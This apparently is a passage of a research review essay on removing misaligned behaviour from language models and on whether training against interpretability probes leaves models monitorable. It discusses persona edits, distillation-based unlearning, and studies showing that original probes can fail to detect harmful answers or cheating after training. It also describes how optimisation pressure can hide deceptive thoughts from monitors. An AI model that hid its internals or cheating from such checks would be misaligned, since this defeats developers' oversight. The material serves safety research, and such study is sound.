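Nadaf did not retrain any of the edited models in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, so the paper does not test whether removed behaviours return with further training. Its abstract could be misread as describing regrowth during training, because it says that after one edit the "carrier", meaning the persona directions in the activations, had "re-formed inside the cleared subspace".

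Nadaf tried three edits and measured how much more probable the models found misaligned answers than aligned ones:

- The first edit tried to delete a general misaligned disposition from the original model while keeping its ability to write villains. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, but the corresponding score for writing bad characters fell by 0.46.
- The second took three models that fine-tuning had made misaligned and subtracted the part of their weight changes that lay along the persona directions. This part was only 0.3% of the total change. In none of the three did the subtraction reduce broad misalignment clearly more than the narrow behaviour.
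- The third stopped six matrices in the original model from writing along the persona directions.

To test whether the third edit had removed anything, Nadaf added a misaligned persona direction to the activations of the edited and unedited models at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers first became clearly more probable at the same strength in both models, although on average they stayed less probable than the aligned answers. For each increase in strength, they gained about 20% more in the edited model than in the unedited one. A random direction had almost no effect.

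When Nadaf searched the edited model's activations for the persona directions again, about 97% of what the search found lay within the directions that the edit was supposed to have cleared. This is probably because the edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream (two in each of the model's 48 layers). The others could still write along the persona directions, so the signal was present without any new training.

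These results are good evidence of suppression, but they don't show how quickly misalignment would return with training. Adding a direction by hand bypasses the edited matrices, so the test mainly shows that later layers still respond to that direction. Nadaf compared the probabilities of fixed answers and did not have the edited models write their own. All three edits relied on directions found in the activations. Fine-tuning had mostly changed the weights along different directions, and Nadaf has not tried editing those after training.

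### Edits to parameter components

There appears to be no published relearning test for edits made with parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues require that turning off any combination of unneeded pieces preserve the predictions of the current weights, but this standard does not cover how fast training could rebuild a deleted piece.

The edit that removed German seems especially easy to undo because it left the piece's read and write directions in the model. Like u in the two-weight example, these directions would help retraining restore German faster.

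Deleting a piece completely should be safer, unless the model has another copy of the same mechanism. Current decomposition methods might miss such copies, because they select the fewest pieces that reproduce the model's output, and one copy is enough. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden copies by deleting a piece both from the full model and from a version running only the needed pieces. If the deletion does much more damage in the reduced version, something else in the full model is probably doing the same job.

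They found preliminary signs of such copies in their decomposition for CSS, but not in another decomposition for code that uses two Python data libraries. The check works for only a small fraction of pieces, so it can't show that a deletion is complete. A retraining test on the German and emoticon edits would take little compute because the model is so small.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

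If the old weights make relearning easy, a developer can train a new network instead of reusing them. Lee and colleagues propose doing this with distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then use the suppressed model as the teacher for a student with random initial weights. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the weights that still contain the suppressed knowledge.

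The experiments used the Korean and arithmetic models and three unlearning methods: RMU, MaxEnt and one that raises the loss on unwanted examples while lowering it on wanted ones. The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

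How much distillation helps depends on the teacher. It helped least when RMU was used to remove multiplication and division. That teacher solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, and it still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget. The MaxEnt teacher solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of those it was meant to forget.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights:

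student's starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities until the student reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on them or has gone through the training data once.

A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. For Korean, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55. This also supports the amended hypothesis, since durability increased as the researchers destroyed more of the old weights. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. Two other methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect when retraining went on longer.

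The evidence is weaker for a model that Lee and colleagues did not train themselves. They applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of test questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in every setting, but the model's average score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

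Sixty per cent of a full training run is a lot of compute to use for removing one behaviour. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one needs much less extra compute, since only the unlearning step is new. But distillation copies everything the teacher still does. If a suppressed model still talks like a pirate whenever a prompt mentions ships, and the distillation text mentions ships, the student will probably learn to do the same.

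## Does training on internal features spoil them as a check on the model?

Tests of a model's answers can miss pirate speech that only some prompts trigger, so a developer may also want to look inside the model with a probe. But if the developer has already trained the model to lower that probe's score, a low score could mean that the pirate speech is gone or just that the probe no longer detects it.

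Critics raised this objection after Goodfire published McGrath's essay, but others had made it before. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes two earlier versions in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and save the tools that show how the model produced it for catching misbehaviour.

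Suppose 90 of a developer's 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and an internal test catches 90% of the deceptive models and never flags an honest one. Then 9 deceptive models and 10 honest ones pass, so 47% of the models that pass are deceptive. Now suppose training on the test's score has cut its detection rate to 20%. If deception is as common as before, 72 deceptive models and 10 honest ones pass, so 88% of the models that pass are deceptive, barely below the 90% without any test. Training on the score might also make deception rarer, but the developer could no longer use the test to find out.

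In the LessWrong discussion *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic defends the slow "guess and check" cycle of training, evaluating and training again, which McGrath wants to replace with control during training. The critic calls the cycle one of the best available assurances that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good.

### Does splitting the gradient avoid the problem?

McGrath's plan would split each update into labelled features and apply only the ones the developer wants, instead of lowering a probe's score. A LessWrong commenter replied that this helps only if the developer knows every part of the update and interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the training pressure moves to the parts that nobody has labelled or fully understood.

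In the earlier example with weights a and b, suppose only a is labelled "pirate speech". If the developer blocks a, training raises b instead, and a monitor that reads only a would still show zero.

Training could use parts of the model that existing tools leave unlabelled. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the parameter component labelled as German also handled Italian. The objection is weaker when the model can fit the data in an acceptable way, because training is then less likely to use the unlabelled parts. McGrath's essay reports no experiment that selects features from an update, so the available evidence comes from methods that train on probes and concept directions.

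### One set of tools for training, another for testing

In the essay, McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training could compromise it as an independent check. As a remedy, McGrath explores training with one set of tools and testing with another.

One way to divide interpretability tools between training and testing is by how much compute they need. A training tool has to run constantly, so it must use little compute. McGrath suggests SAEs, transcoders and parameter decompositions for this role. A thorough test before release happens only once, so it can use tools that need much more compute. These could include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

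In a footnote, McGrath concedes that the tools may not be independent enough. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so several could fail at once on a model whose representations no longer fit that assumption. McGrath is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

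McGrath repeated the condition in the discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, endorsing these techniques in a frontier training run only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". Critics there doubted that Goodfire, given its commercial incentives, was the right company to judge the risk. McGrath replied that the leading AI companies were unlikely to be major customers, but did not promise never to sell to them.

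### Where the burden of proof lies

Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that only experiments can settle how much damage training on internals does. All training optimises a model against an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Developers already train on behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept that but forbid training on internals.

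One example from the discussion under the post is the reward model in RLHF, which is often a language model with a single linear readout from its last layer, much like a probe. Developers have trained against such models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. This is reassuring only for some methods, because a reward model is normally a separate, frozen network. The model in training can affect the activations that produce its score only by changing what it writes.

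Nanda considers some methods riskier than others. If a developer trains against a frozen probe, Nanda thinks a new probe will probably still work on the finished model. Refitting the probe every 100 steps seems more dangerous, because training then works against every probe the developer can fit and may produce a model that is hard to probe at all, though Nanda acknowledges that refitting would probably also make the training more effective. Nanda would also worry less about using internals to improve a model's coding style than about using them to make it safe, because the latter is more likely to damage the tools that auditors need.

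Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training spoiled these checks. In February 2026, he did not trust any existing lie detector for language models and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental.

A commenter answers that the important thing is to have a detector that played no part in training. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If they also train on the chain of thought, they can still check the model's activations. If they then train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no check left that was kept out of training, and the obvious explanation is that the model's internals have become harder to read.

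The same commenter thinks AI companies misplace the burden of proof, because they assume that a useful technique does not hide misbehaviour until someone proves that it does. The commenter's example is training on the chain of thought. Anthropic did this at first, and OpenAI had to write a paper to show that it can make the reasoning misleading. A method that seems to stop cheating might therefore go into use before anyone has an unaffected detector to check it with.

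Nanda replies that "held-out detector" covers many tools. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, probes for others may be fine. Nanda also thinks outsiders could easily show that a technique hides misbehaviour, even if the company selling it never checked.

That is a good reason to allow the research, but it doesn't address the point about deployment. Outsiders can run such a check only if they have access to the model or reproduce the method on another model. A company that wants to train its own model this way is best placed to produce the evidence.

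### Five ways to check again

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues published such evidence for Mechanistic Shaping, Goodfire's method of training against concept directions, and for several alternatives. They distinguish five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original monitor the developer has to change after training:

| Level | What can still detect the concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
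| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

The meaning of "still monitorable" depends on the level. At level 1, a developer can keep using the old probe. At levels 2 to 4, the information is still in the model, but the developer has to notice that the old probe has failed and find labelled examples to train a new one. Level 5 does not show whether the concept is readable at all inside the trained model.

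In the language-model experiments, a new linear probe at the same layer recovered the concept. The original direction's score for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931 (1 is perfect) after training with the reliance penalty on sycophancy, while a new linear probe scored 1 throughout training.

The image experiments had exceptions. In the bird classifier, some of the last-layer penalties that gave the highest accuracy left the background undetectable even to a new nonlinear probe. That probe was more powerful than the part of the network that still had to use those activations, so the classifier probably could not use the background either.

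### Letting gradients through the probe

For cheating and harmful answers, how well the original probe still worked after training depended mainly on whether training passed gradients through the probe's score or used the score only as a reward. The next table compares the two methods. Cheating is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions. Harmful answers use the same measure as sycophancy. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

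| Concept | Original probe before training | Original probe after, gradient blocked | Original probe after, gradient let through | New linear probe, gradient let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

To isolate the effect of the gradient, Fel and colleagues compared two training runs. The first used a loss based on a frozen copy of the model, and the second added a loss that passed through a fixed probe on the model's own activations. With the added loss, the original probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Because both runs included the first loss, this comparison is better evidence about the gradient than one between two complete methods.

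A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* explains why blocking the gradient through the probe should help. Suppose harmful answers produce the activation (1, 0) and the probe reads the first number. Training could make them produce (0, 1) instead and adjust the later weights to match. The model would write the same answers with the same probabilities, but the probe would read 0. A gradient through the probe directly favours this change. A reward favours some answers over others, so it doesn't directly push the model to represent the same answer differently.

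The post itself takes the opposite view, arguing that reinforcement learning may still reach the same result more slowly, because it will reinforce any lie that the model happens to tell and the probe misses. Byrnes acknowledges a similar weakness in a proposal for systems that keep beliefs and desires in separate parts. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs, but the resulting reward would update only the desires, so training would not directly change what the tool reads. If the system came across a deceptive plan by chance and the tool missed it, the plan could still earn a high reward. Byrnes thinks that training ordinary language models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea, because these models don't have this separation.

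McGrath's essay reports a result that supports blocking the gradient. In Goodfire's hallucination project, where the rewards came from a frozen copy of the model, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations after billions of tokens of training.

The original probe can remain useful after a concept's direction moves. In Mistral, the average difference between harmful and safe answers turned by about 50 degrees under the frozen-copy reward, but the original probe still scored 0.84. If a difference changed from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it would turn by 50 degrees, but a probe that uses only the first number would still measure a difference of 1. The probe would fail if the first number shrank or became noisier, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

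### Longer training and refitted probes

After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, Mistral's original probe scored 0.30. It usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, so relying on it would have been worse than having no probe. New linear probes scored 0.83–0.87 across the layers, and a nonlinear probe scored only 0.02–0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without a harm penalty. Someone with labelled examples could therefore still easily recover the information about harm.

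Switching to an original probe at another layer would not have solved the problem. The training loss was applied at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers. McGrath's proposal to use different tools for training and testing could have the same problem, since an activation oracle built for the original model would also read activations that training has changed. Nanda lists the oracle's reliability after such training as an open question.

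These runs do not support Nanda's distinction between frozen and refitted probes. After 50 updates, the original probe had lost about the same amount of accuracy whether the researchers froze the training probe or refitted it after every update, and a new linear probe worked in both cases. But the worry has some support elsewhere in the study, where repeatedly deleting a concept's direction could push the concept into a nonlinear encoding that linear probes could not read. Fifty updates may be too few to show whether a refitted penalty eventually has the same effect.

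### How far the monitoring results go

The tests for cheating and harmful answers used text that the trained models had not written. For cheating, the researchers ran the original model's attempts through the trained model and checked whether a probe could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. For harmful answers, they used 1,000 answers from a public dataset. The comparison is fair because every model processed the same text. However, a model that had learned a new way to cheat might produce activations unlike any in the test.

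All the tests also start with a concept that someone has named. Fitting a new probe for harmfulness requires examples of harmful and harmless answers, and a developer cannot collect examples of a behaviour that nobody knows about. High scores on known concepts therefore do not refute the objection that training pressure moves to the unlabelled parts of a model. They also provide little evidence about deception, for which reliable labels are hard to get.

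The language models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters, and the harmfulness results come from single runs. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models and training runs, and they leave the effect of longer training to future work. As Goodfire employees, they have an interest in showing that this kind of training is safe, although they report the cases in which the original probes failed.
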